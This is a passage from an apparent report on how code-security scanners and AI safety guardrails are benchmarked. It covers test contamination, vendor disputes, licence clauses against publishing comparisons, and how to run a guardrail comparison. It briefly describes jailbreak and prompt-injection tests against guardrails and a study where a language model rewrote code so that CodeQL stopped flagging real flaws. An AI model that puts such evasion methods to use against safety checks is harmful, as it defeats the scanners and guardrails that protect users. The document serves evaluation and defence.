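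A perfect score doesn't prove special-casing either. Datadog's product uses interactive application security testing (IAST), which watches data inside an application as it runs. In a decoy, the branch that would be dangerous never runs, so an IAST tool has nothing to flag. But IAST can check only code that runs, and OWASP supplies a crawler that opens every page of the Benchmark. A customer would need the same coverage to expect similar results. And if SonarSource is right about the disputed cases, a scanner has to give some wrong answers to score 100.

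### How test prompts get into training data

Guardrail developers can tune thresholds and policies to a public test in the same way. Training can also fit a guardrail to the test unintentionally, because the training texts may include test prompts or close copies. Researchers call this contamination.

Scanners that use language models now face this problem too. According to *OpenAnt* (2026), the OWASP Benchmark and Juliet are probably in the training data of models that analyse code. *QASecClaw* (2026) nevertheless used the OWASP Benchmark to test such a scanner.

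Copies are hard to avoid because guardrail collections borrow from each other. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that 5.1% of the prompts in its collection had a near-copy in WildGuard's training and test data, and 18.6% had one in BeaverTails, which shares a source with it. Near-copies also occur within a single collection. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, were nearly identical to others in the set. A guardrail that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest, so the test contains far fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

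In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited the training data of their own guardrail, a small model for Russian and English. The data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA collection, although they had tried to remove such overlaps before training. It also overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian collection of prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions). The overlap with the English version of that collection was only 0.07%, but the search could not detect translations.

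Overlap counts can also be too high. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) attributes some of its matches between training and test replies to stock refusal phrases that many chatbots use.

### Young's public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young looked for signs of contamination without access to training data. Young ran each of ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The public set had 800 harmful prompts, mostly known jailbreaks, and 500 ordinary messages, while the new set had 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones.

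The table shows accuracy for the nine guardrails that Young compared on both sets. Most guardrails classify harmless prompts more accurately than harmful ones, and the new set has a larger share of harmful prompts, so they would do worse on it even if they recognised harm equally well in both. The last column gives an estimate of this effect, based on each guardrail's overall results.

| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Fall expected from the mix alone |
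|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
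| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of the fall for Llama Guard 3 8B, which let through most harmful prompts in both sets, but very little of the fall for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so its recall fell from about 90% on the public prompts to between 29 and 36% on the new ones. Chance can't explain that drop either, because the margin of error for a sample of 145 is about 8 points.

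Young considers Granite Guardian 3.2 the best at generalising because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. That fall is within the margin of error, and the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets would explain most of it anyway. The size of the fall is also a poor measure of quality. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones, and so appear to generalise better than all the others. Granite Guardian's score is also hard to interpret because it apparently gave no readable verdict on about 38% of all harmful prompts. It flagged 49.9% and passed 12.5%.

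Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training or learned their style too closely, but acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The new prompts may also have been harder. Young created them for the study and notes a possible bias towards styles likely to succeed. They were less openly harmful than many of the public ones, and some of the labels are debatable. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Two annotators may agree that this is harmful in context, while a guardrail allows it under a sensible policy.

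Guardrails also did poorly on some public prompts. The ten guardrails averaged error rates of 55% and 57% on the two collections of known jailbreaks, even though at least one of the collections dates from 2022 and 2023. They should have done better if they had generally memorised such prompts with the right labels.

Another result counts against the idea that Qwen3Guard has mainly memorized public tests. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same 8-billion-parameter version on Russian requests from a private test set. It missed 8% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. Those requests may have been easier than Young's, but if so, difficulty matters at least as much as whether a prompt is new.

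Young also found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the larger ones, and suggested that larger models may memorise more. But memorisation should have helped the larger versions on the public prompts, and they scored lower there too.

### Testing for contamination directly

A guardrail that has memorized particular prompts should do better on those than on other prompts from the same collection. Oblakov and colleagues checked for this by removing the 199 Aegis prompts that exactly matched their training data. Their guardrail's F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. A much stricter rule removed 394 prompts and lowered F1 to 0.809. Even a large overlap may therefore add little to a score, at least for a small guardrail like theirs. The same check could not detect memorization of the Russian prompt injections, because the guardrail had missed only 4 of 4,417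 and would have had nearly perfect recall on any subset.

Retraining without the suspect training data is a stronger test, though usually only the developer can do it. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, reports that performance did not fall systematically after retraining without examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 collections with 105,000 texts in total. Fomin trained on all the collections but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The usual procedure instead mixes the collections and sets aside some texts from each for testing.

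The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the area was 0.996 under the usual procedure and 0.912 with whole collections held out. The chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Across four language models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

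Fomin searched for duplicates across the collections and found that 10.5% of the texts had exact copies elsewhere, all harmless, so leaked attacks don't explain this fall. A more likely explanation is that each collection has its own style. Some contained only attacks and others only harmless texts, so a classifier could label those texts correctly just by recognising their source. A separate classifier, trained only to name the source, was right 96.6% of the time. However, removing the features that seemed most tied to particular collections hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

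Commercial guardrails may behave differently from Fomin's classifiers, but the experiment shows that accuracy can drop on new material even if none of the test attacks were in the training data. A change of task can have a bigger effect. In Fomin's comparison, a prompt injection detector from the company ProtectAI flagged every attempt to extract a secret password but none of the plainly harmful requests.

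### Private, renewed and paired tests

A private test keeps developers from training on the prompts or looking up the answers. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations before development and ran the finished guardrail on them once. It caught 91% of the harmful requests, compared with 89% and 79% on two of the three tests they had used during development. But it also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on the same two tests. The developers had little reason to expect so many false alarms from their other tests. The reserved replies came from role-play, an unfamiliar style that may explain much of the difference.

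A private test becomes less reliable if developers can keep submitting new versions. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true recall of 80%, on 100 private harmful texts. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 87% by luck. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of attempts and keeping some texts for a final run. Keeping a test private also makes mistakes in its answers harder to find. NIST and the makers of Frama-C could correct hundreds of Juliet's answers only because they had access to the cases.

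A private test may not be independent either. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write their own 50-prompt test. An early version of their guardrail had an F1 of 0.87 on that test but only 0.667 on 200 prompts from the public JailbreakBench. Half the prompts in JailbreakBench are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would also have scored 0.667.

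Testers can also replace test material regularly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes tests drawn from live traffic for six new kinds of threat, excluding examples used for training. For code, *JavaVulBench* (2026) asks users to report a separate score for vulnerabilities published after a model's training data ended. This is useful, but *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) warns that information about a flaw may circulate before its official publication, and that a test limited to recent flaws leaves out older ones that still matter.

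Each new edition of a test may be easier or harder than the last, so if a guardrail's score falls from 85% to 75%, that doesn't show much unless the tester also runs the older guardrails on the new edition. Updating the test matters more for guardrails than for scanners because attackers adapt to guardrails, so a fixed test overstates their protection.

Paired cases, such as the contrasting prompts in XSTest, stop a guardrail from scoring well just by recognising the style of a collection. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, matched harmful requests about drugs with harmless ones about pharmacology. But pairs don't protect against leaked test data, because a model can memorise both answers.

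### Automatically generated variants

The simplest variants change only names. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* recommends random user names, passwords and file paths for each copy of a test. It also recommends canaries, unique strings that help reveal whether a model has trained on the test. New names would defeat a scanner that looks up answers, but not one that recognises a template.

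Researchers have been testing scanners with deeper changes for years. *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (2018) planted unwanted behaviour in Android apps to see what the tools would miss. Language models now make such variants easier to produce and more varied. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite programs to preserve their behaviour, repair a flaw or add one. A scanner's warnings should stay the same when the behaviour is preserved, disappear when a flaw is repaired and appear when one is added.

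They found 66 separate faults in six SAST tools, and the tools' developers have confirmed or fixed 32 of them. In one case, the model repaired a program that used memory after releasing it. A tool that checks the program as it runs confirmed the flaw was gone, but the scanner LockBud still warned about it. Like the discrimination rate, this kind of test can catch a scanner that reacts to the code around a flaw rather than to the flaw itself.

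The variants need checking too. *StaAgent* (2025) reports that its language model sometimes fixed a flaw by accident, so a scanner that correctly reported nothing seemed to have missed it. Zhang and colleagues' automatic checks removed 47.8% of their false alarms, and people had to sort through the rest. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) is stricter. It draws its rules from Rust's reference manual and checks that each rule applies before using it to change a program.

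The result also depends heavily on the instructions for writing variants. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, took 172 real flaws in JavaScript packages that CodeQL had detected. They showed a language model each warning and asked for three natural-looking rewrites that kept the flaw. For 26.2% of the flaws, at least one rewrite made the warning disappear. When they asked the same model only to tidy up the code, without showing it the warning, CodeQL still detected every flaw. The 26.2% figure therefore applies to changes aimed at CodeQL's warnings, not to ordinary editing.

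Counting variants can exaggerate the number of faults. In Cao and colleagues' study, 70 rewrites silenced a warning, but 43 of them exploited the same gap in how CodeQL models one library function, so one repair could fix most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping similar variants before counting faults.

Generated variants can test guardrails too. When Oblakov and colleagues applied eight kinds of mechanical or stylistic change to a set of Russian requests, their guardrail's miss rate rose from 4% to 12% and its false positive rate from 5% to 14%. People have to read at least a sample of the rewritten prompts to check that they are still harmful, because they can't run a prompt to find out, as Zhang and colleagues could with code.

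Developers can also train on the output of a known generator. Five of the eight kinds of change in that test had appeared in the guardrail's training data. The guardrail's miss rate was highest, at 31%, for one of the other three.

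## Vendor tests, vendor objections and limits on publication

Vendors that score well on a public test usually want customers to know. In September 2015, Contrast Security announced that its product had scored 92% on the OWASP Benchmark and that the best commercial SAST tool had scored 33%. The OWASP board had received complaints by October, and in December it demoted the Benchmark project.

### The 2015 dispute over the OWASP Benchmark

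OWASP lists Dave Wichers as the Benchmark's leader and credits Juan Gama and Nick Sanidas with developing the first release. According to OWASP's *User:Wichers*, Wichers had co-founded a security consultancy and sat on OWASP's board from 2004 to 2013. Jeff Williams, Contrast's co-founder and chief technology officer, had chaired OWASP for eight years, so the two had probably served together for much of that time. Competitors therefore had some reason to ask whether Contrast shaped the test, though these ties don't show that it did.

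The US Department of Homeland Security helped to pay for the project. The money may not have paid for the original design, because OWASP announced the support on 27 August 2015, when versions 1.0 and 1.1 were already out and a beta of version 1.2 had just followed. Contrast Security publicised the connection in the title of a press release, *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015), which gave the scores and quoted one of the department's programme managers. DAST tools scored even lower than SAST tools in it, with 18% for the best free product and 17% for the best commercial one.

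The release called these figures accuracy, which made the competitors look worse than they were. OWASP's score is recall minus the false positive rate, so on a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound cases, a tool that scores 33 classifies 66.5% of them correctly, and a tool that scores 92 classifies 96% correctly. Contrast would still be far ahead, but a customer who reads "33% accurate" will think that the scanner is wrong two times out of three.

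The public argument had started before the release came out. Jason Schmitt, who ran HP's scanner business Fortify, had criticised IAST tools, which watch data inside an application as it runs and are the kind Contrast sells. Williams (2015) replied on 22 September, in *Why It's Insane To Trust Static Analysis*, that static tools need experts to set them up and to sort through their false alarms, each of which takes ten minutes to several hours. Williams cited the OWASP Benchmark, on which the best static tools had scored in the low 30s, as evidence.

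Veracode, another scanner vendor, commented a day later and disclosed that it resold Contrast's product. It welcomed the Benchmark but thought people were using the scores unfairly. One of its complaints was that some comparisons mixed versions of the test. Version 1.1 had more than 20,000 cases and the beta of 1.2 had fewer than 3,000, so scores on the two are hard to compare.

Contrast's release seems to describe a different version of the test from the one that produced the scores it reports. It describes a test with over 21,000 cases, but OWASP calls the beta of version 1.2, which has fewer cases, the first fully runnable version. DAST tools need a running application, so their scores must have come from version 1.2, and Contrast's own score probably did too.

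Veracode also wanted OWASP to publish recall and the false positive rate separately instead of subtracting the false positive rate from recall. A tool with 65% recall and a 35% false positive rate scores 30, and so does a tool that finds 30% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. Williams had also written in the article that buyers need both figures, and OWASP's chart shows both, but the press release gave neither.

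Contrast Security, which later reported a score of 100%, defended the subtraction by arguing that a false alarm takes about as long to investigate as a real flaw. That argument holds only if flawed and sound cases are equally common, which they are not in real programs.

Outsiders could not check the 33% figure, because Contrast did not name the product behind it and OWASP published only anonymous scorecards and an average for six commercial SAST tools. OWASP probably stopped there because the tools' licences forbid publishing more. To rebut the figure, a competitor would have had to publish its own score.

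OWASP (2016) describes how the dispute ended. Board members met the project's leaders and the vendor in October to express their "deep concern" about marketing and neutrality. On 9 December they moved the Benchmark back to Incubator status, OWASP's level for early projects, until it had several community supporters and was independent of vendors. They also planned stricter rules on the use of OWASP's name. OWASP does not name the vendor, but Contrast's campaign is the one that fits. The board still considered the Benchmark a useful tool that deserved further work, but objected to the use of an early and "technically limited" test to promote a product.

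### When a vendor's objection holds up

A vendor's objection is not wrong just because it would raise the vendor's score. Most objections to scanner tests make one of four claims, and different evidence would support each of them:

| Claim | Evidence that would uphold it |
|---|---|
| The cases are unrealistic | Results on real programs that differ from those on the test |
| The answers are wrong | A working attack on a "sound" case, or code that shows a "flawed" case to be harmless |
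| The tool doesn't cover the category | A list of supported categories that the vendor published before the test |
| The test favours one type of tool | A rerun in which all tools get the same help |

Most of the Benchmark's cases are simpler than real applications, so anyone can object that they are unrealistic. The objection matters if results differ on real code. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Contrast's free static scanner, a different product from the one in the 2015 release, ranked first on the Benchmark but last on real code.

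The same complaint can also excuse a poor score. Tristant's *Java SAST Benchmarks*, written for SonarSource, warns readers not to trust such tests blindly and says the company puts accuracy on real Java code first. The article gives no measurement of that accuracy, so a vendor with a bad scanner could make the same claim.

Tristant makes a much better case about wrong answers. WebGoat is a deliberately flawed application that OWASP provides for teaching, and some people use it to test scanners. One lesson is about server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. Students solve it by changing `tom.png` to `jerry.png` in the address of an image. But the code only compares the text with the expected answer and never sends a request, so there is no such flaw for a scanner to find. Anyone can check this by reading about 20 lines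 of code. By Tristant's count, 11 of the 28 lessons either fake their flaw or depend on what the application is meant to do.

Checkmarx's objection to decoys in unreachable code is harder to separate from its interests. The company says that security experts expect warnings about such code and make developers fix it, but it cites no evidence, and accepting the argument would reclassify many of its false positives as correct warnings. OWASP denies that the Benchmark contains any unreachable code, at least on purpose. Checkmarx is right that it does contain some, because a decoy whose condition always holds has a branch that never runs.

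OWASP offers a sensible compromise for decoys that contain poor code but no exploitable flaw. If a scanner lets users tell such weaknesses apart from exploitable flaws, the scoring program can leave out warnings about them. A vendor that sincerely regards these warnings as useful extra information can label them and keep reporting them without hurting its score.

Other answers stay in dispute even when everybody agrees about the code. Early versions of the Benchmark treated cross-site scripting through a cookie as harmless, because an attacker would usually need another scripting flaw to plant the cookie. Fortify and the makers of the DAST tools Burp and Arachni disagreed. OWASP saw good arguments on both sides and removed the cases on 25 August 2015. Removing them was fair to the tools, but a test that drops every disputed case will eventually contain only flaws that all the vendors handle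 in the same way.

Objections about coverage often correctly explain a tool's poor results. For example, OWASP publishes results for PMD, a free tool that checks code quality, but notes that PMD has no security rules. PMD's failure to find security flaws therefore doesn't show how well it checks code quality.

SonarSource gave a similar argument more emphasis. Some of the Benchmark's cases store a visitor's input under a name such as "userid". If the program later uses that value to identify the visitor, an attacker can pose as someone else. The same code is probably harmless if it stores a preferred language under the name "lang". Tristant argues that a static scanner can't reliably tell these cases apart, and reports that SonarSource therefore excluded about 7% of the Benchmark's cases from its own list of expected findings.

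Even if a vendor can explain why its scanner misses a type of flaw, customers still have those flaws in their code. Suppose a scanner finds 80 of 100 flaws, and 7 of the 20 it misses are of this type. Leaving out those 7 raises its recall from 80% to 86%. The vendor can fairly publish the 86% figure if it publishes the 80% figure beside it.

Veracode's remaining complaint was that the test favored IAST tools, because OWASP's crawler gave them better coverage than most customers would get. Veracode suggested multiplying an IAST tool's score by the share of code that customers actually exercise, and gave 65% as an example. This correction is reasonable because an IAST tool raises no alarms, correct or false, about code that never runs. At 65%, Contrast's score would fall from 92 to about 60, still well above the best SAST tool's 33. It would fall to 33 only if the customer's tests reached about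 36% of the code.

So the objection was right about the size of Contrast's lead, but Contrast still ranked ahead. Veracode concluded that customers need some of every kind of security testing, which was in its commercial interest because it sold seven kinds. Static tools don't cover everything either. Williams pointed out that they can lose track of data inside libraries or stop analyzing complicated code without telling the user.

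### Anonymity in exchange for participation

NIST avoided much of this trouble by declining to name a winner. It says that SATE is not meant to evaluate tools or choose the best one, and its SATE V report identifies the tools only by letter. In earlier rounds, NIST published the tools' warnings and its own analysis of them. In *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) V*, it announced that it would publish neither "in order to encourage wider participation", although toolmakers could release their own data.

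Toolmakers ran their own tools and could withdraw from the test, and both of these could make the published results look better than the market as a whole. They received the test programs on 3 June 2013 and had until 3 September to withdraw, and NIST promised never to disclose the involvement of any that did. If ten tools enter, five with 20% recall and five with 5%, and three of the weaker ones withdraw, the average rises from 12.5% to 15.7% though no tool has improved. NIST also gave the teams the list of known CVEs in the test programs, so a team could have worked out its results on those before deciding whether to stay.

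NIST then showed the toolmakers its preliminary verdicts and gave them two months to send corrections. This helps catch mistakes, and the analysts made many. But a toolmaker has little reason to report a mistake in its own favour. Suppose 15 of a tool's 30 sampled warnings are correct, and the analysts wrongly reject three of these while wrongly accepting three others. The errors cancel out, so measured precision is still the correct 50%. If the toolmaker gets only the three wrong rejections changed, its measured precision rises to 60%.

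It is hard to tell whether anonymity brought in more participants. Eight toolmakers took part in SATE 2009 and eleven tools analysed Wireshark in SATE VI, which is consistent with NIST's hope that it would. But the number of scanners on the market probably also changed in those years, and the rounds tested the tools on different programs.

Identifying tools by letter instead of name may have helped NIST attract participants, but it left buyers with less information. A company can learn from SATE V that the best of eight tools found only a fifth of the artificial C and C++ flaws, which is a good reason not to rely on one scanner, but it can't learn which tool that was. Toolmakers may publish their own results, but those with good results have more reason to do so. A buyer could ask each vendor which letter stood for its tool, and a refusal would be informative.

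The NSA's Center for Assured Software ran all nine tools itself in its 2010 study on the Juliet cases, according to the NSA's *Sticking to the Facts* (2011). Six of the tools were commercial and three were open source, and all ran in their default configurations. Staff mapped each tool's warning types to the flaws in the test, and a program scored most results by whether the warning pointed to a function named "bad" or "good". Because the vendors did not run the tools, they could not tune them for the test or choose which warnings to submit.

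The centre divided the flaws into 13 classes. The average tool covered 8 of them and found 22% of the flaws in those classes. If the classes had been equally large, it would have found about 14% of all the flaws in the test. In three classes, including error handling, one of the two open-source Java tools had the highest F1 of all the tools, including the commercial ones.

The NSA did not try to choose a best tool either, and its public slides call the products Tool 1 to Tool 9. Running the tools itself prevented vendor influence, but the published results did not help buyers choose a product. It also risked letting poor default settings hide what a tool could do, and for 2011 the centre planned to ask vendors which settings to use. That is a good arrangement if the tester runs the tools and publishes the settings, because vendors can then object to the set-up before the test as well as to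 the result.

NIST had to offer toolmakers something because it relied on them to run their own products. Researchers can run downloadable guardrails themselves, and Harsh and colleagues tested 14 of them without having to hide any names. A bargain like SATE's is therefore likely to reappear mainly among hosted guardrails, where the seller controls access.

### Licences that forbid published comparisons

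Sellers can also use their licences to control what customers publish. Miller and Heymann, in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, date the practice to 1983. After a conference paper compared seven database systems, including its own, Oracle changed its licence to prevent such publications. People call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, who helped run the comparison.

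In 2009, Miller, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and a colleague compared the results of two scanners, Fortify and Coverity, with those of a skilled analyst who had searched the same software by hand. The tools found only a small share of the serious flaws that the analyst had found, and reported thousands of weaknesses that did not affect security. The licences at the time allowed publication, but years later one company's lawyers demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university's lawyers resisted and won. A researcher without such support might well have given in, or left the product out of the study.

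Coverity's licence was changing at about the time of that paper. Coverity's version 2009.2 already forbade customers to disclose comparisons with other products, and Coverity kept the same wording in version 2010.2. Newer terms differ in how much they allow. The table compares the 2010 clause with Checkmarx's *Terms of Service*, with Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) and with an archived version of the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business:

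| Seller | Date of terms | What customers may do with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Coverity | 2010 | Not disclose any comparison with other products to a third party |
| Checkmarx | In force in November 2026 | Not use the scanner or its output for "competitive benchmarking", and not give its reports to third parties unless the law requires it |
| Palo Alto Networks | February 2025 | Not publish "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" |
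| AWS | Archived, undated | Publish tests, but only with everything needed to repeat them |

Whether an academic test is "competitive" under Checkmarx's terms is debatable, but the ban on sharing reports would still make it hard to publish detailed evidence. Checkmarx itself may publish benchmarking insights from its customers' usage data if the data don't identify the customers.

Palo Alto Networks is a general security company, and its terms apply to all its software and subscriptions. They presumably cover its service for screening AI application traffic, although the clause doesn't mention guardrails. The agreement is probably still in force, since the newest replaced version in Palo Alto Networks' *Legal Document Archive* dates from June 2022. DeWitt clauses have therefore carried over from scanners to companies that also sell guardrails, which is to be expected if sellers use them to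 control their reputations.

Not every vendor has a DeWitt clause. AWS, which sells a guardrail as part of its Bedrock service, allows comparisons on two conditions. Anyone who runs one must give AWS all the information needed to replicate it and include that information in anything they publish. They must also let AWS test their own products in return, even if the terms of those products forbid it.

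The first condition promotes the openness that scanner tests often lacked, but it conflicts with keeping test prompts secret. Guardrail testers who keep prompts secret so that developers can't train on them must hand them over if others need them to replicate the results. To follow both principles, testers would have to retire each set of prompts once the results came out and write new ones for the next round.

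Even without such a clause, a private test of a hosted guardrail isn't fully private. Testers can run a static scanner on their own machines, but they have to send every prompt to a hosted guardrail's servers. The seller could then keep the prompts and train on them, though at least one seller has promised not to.

### When guardrail sellers run the test

Lakera's product, Lakera Guard, detects attempts to override a model's instructions, and the company's *PINT Benchmark* tests such detectors. Lakera states in the benchmark's notes that Lakera Guard is not directly trained on any of the inputs and will not be, even if customers happen to submit the same texts in normal use. This promise addresses the most obvious objection, but outsiders can't verify it, and it doesn't rule out that Lakera trained on similar texts or chose a threshold after looking at the results. Lakera also invites others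 to add scores for their own services, but those services would still be tested on prompts and labels that Lakera chose.

The publisher of a security benchmark almost always wins it, according to *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson works for Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, and includes in the criticism the company's own recent test of AI-based scanners, which Endor Labs won with an F1 of 0.465. Johnson's general claim is an impression from wide reading rather than a count, and it concerns security tools in general, not guardrails.

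A count of published wins would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company compares its guardrail with four equally good competitors, and so has a 20% chance of coming first on any one test. If it runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best result, it will have a win to publish 89% of the time, even if nobody has manipulated the prompts or the labels. A fair count would require a list of the tests made before anyone saw the results, but vendors rarely announce tests before running them.

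One of the choices that could have favoured the publisher is whose definition of harm the labels follow. In the original Llama Guard paper, Meta's guardrail and OpenAI's service each did better, relative to the other, on its own developer's dataset. This can happen without either company cheating.

Vendors also choose how to run their competitors' products. Mistral AI's researchers, for example, disclosed that they averaged Qwen3Guard's results over the two ways of counting its "controversial" label. This spared them from choosing between the two, but an operator would pick whichever setting suited its traffic better. In Harsh and colleagues' test, averaging would have given Qwen3Guard an F1 of about 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the better setting.

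Publishers also decide where the list of correct answers comes from. Endor Labs pooled the findings of all the tools in its test and added flaws that its researchers found by hand. Only the manual review found 43% of the flaws on the final list. Without it, the list would have contained only the other 57%, and a tool that found 40% of all the listed flaws would have appeared to find 70%. Johnson acknowledges that the list still lacks any flaw that both the tools and the reviewers missed. A guardrail seller that builds its test from texts that existing guardrails flag would inflate recall in the same way.

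Johnson also says that two leading general-purpose models beat the company's product in some categories, that some tools failed to run reliably on every project, and that Endor Labs published only combined results although it had run the tools several times. Such details make a seller's test more credible because critics can use them against it. Some guardrail developers also publish unflattering results. The makers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro reported that their guardrail wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies in their private test.

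Third parties can collect sellers' results, but they can't make them comparable afterwards. Mozilla.ai keeps a registry of guardrail scores that it measured itself or took from other publications. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, its software treats two scores as comparable only if conditions such as the exact revision of the test data are the same. That rule would have separated scores from the two versions of the OWASP Benchmark that vendors were mixing in 2015. But it leaves gaps. The registry's page on *Lakera Guard* has no benchmark results, so a buyer who wants to compare that product has to look elsewhere or run a test.

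### Rules for testers and advertisers

Antivirus vendors disputed tests of their products long before AI guardrails existed, and in 2008 they and the testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its testing standard, adopted in 2018, sets rules for how a test is run but lets the tester decide which product wins. Testers must publish a plan in advance, notify the vendors whose products they will test and give them a chance to comment.

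If such rules had applied to Larry Suto's 2010 comparison, Burp's maker could have objected to the set-up before the results came out, in time for Suto to fix it. An advance plan would also show when a tester had run a test but withheld the results, information that any count of sellers' wins lacks.

Vendors could gain too much influence over the people who test their products. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and three security vendors in 2018, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. It dropped the case the next year, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. A similar body for guardrails would be easier to trust if operators and independent researchers could outvote vendors, and if testers who didn't join could still buy and test the products.

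Other rules apply only after a test and limit how companies advertise their results. MLCommons, whose AILuminate benchmark measures the safety of AI systems, requires these advertisements to be clear and correct. Companies may not use the benchmark's name in a way that suggests MLCommons endorses their products. OWASP's rules were not strict enough in 2015, and it began rewriting its branding guidelines only after the damage was done. Under rules like those of MLCommons, Contrast could still have published its 92%, but it would have had trouble describing a competitor's score of 33 as "33% accurate".

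## How to run and read a guardrail comparison

Suppose a mobile phone company wants a guardrail for its customer-service assistant and has narrowed the choice to three products, A, B and C. It plans to test them itself and publish the results. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps are based on problems in real tests of scanners and guardrails.

### Decision, policy and prompts

The company first writes down how it will decide. It will buy at most one guardrail to check customers' messages, and will consider only those that wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless messages. Of these, it will choose the one that catches the most attempts to take over a customer's account, because that kind of fraud costs it the most. If it chose the measure later, it could pick whichever one favoured the product it already liked.

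UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from the French evaluation institute INESIA, which says testers with few resources should ask which results would change the next step. If the company would buy A whatever the results, it can skip the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments' AI institutes, recommends preregistration, which includes approving a draft of the results report before work on the model starts. For the phone company, that means drawing up the results tables with empty cells. The company also checks that the three licences allow publication.

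Next it sets one policy, since otherwise each labeller would apply their own. The policy forbids taking over an account, accessing other customers' data, overriding the assistant's instructions and threatening staff. Insults without a threat are allowed, because angry customers often have a real complaint.

The company then collects several types of test material, because each type lacks something that another has:

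| Material | Harmful | Harmless | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages written for the policy, in matched pairs | 750 | 750 | Tells whether a guardrail reacts to the request or only to the topic |
| Published attacks | 600 | None | Covers known disguises |
| Past incidents | 150 | None | Covers failures the company has already had |
| Logged customer messages | Very few | About 20,000 | Measures false alarms in normal use |

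In one pair, a customer asks how to move their own number to a new SIM card, and another asks how to move an ex-partner's number without the ex-partner noticing. The published attacks matter because disguising a request can change results a lot. In a draft benchmark from MLCommons, 35 of 39 chatbots got a lower safety grade when the prompts included jailbreaks.

The company sets aside a third of the harmful prompts and their harmless partners, and half of the logged messages, for tuning. It keeps the remaining 1,000 harmful prompts, 500 harmless partners and 10,000 logged messages private for the final run, so that nobody can fit a guardrail to them.

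NAAIMES suggests nearly the opposite split, with 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run. With 1,500 harmful prompts, the final run would have only 300 to 450, and a lead of two percentage points would be six to nine prompts. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute numbers matter more. Its advice is mainly for tests of what a model can do, where testers may rewrite the instructions many times. That takes more tuning items than setting a guardrail's threshold does.

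### Labels

Two people label each written or collected prompt independently, and a third settles disagreements, because one person's labeling mistake would otherwise count as a guardrail's error.

Labelling all 20,000 logged messages twice would take 40,000 judgements. The company can avoid most of that work, because a false alarm can occur only on a message that a guardrail flagged. If the three guardrails flag about 500 of the 10,000 final messages between them, people need to read only those 500 to count the false alarms. Harmful messages are so rare in the logs that almost all of the 10,000 are harmless, so the company can use 10,000 as the approximate denominator for each guardrail's false alarm rate. The company mixes in 500 unflagged messages so that the labellers can't assume that every message they read was flagged. This method doesn't measure recall on real traffic, since nobody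 reads most of the messages that all three guardrails passed.

A tester can also use disagreement between the guardrails to choose which labels to recheck, but not to decide which are wrong. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models to find doubtful answers in their cybersecurity benchmarks. An automated check of 998 such answers confirmed 238 as errors and cleared 653. A tester who had adopted the models' majority view would have replaced many good answers with bad ones.

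### The two runs

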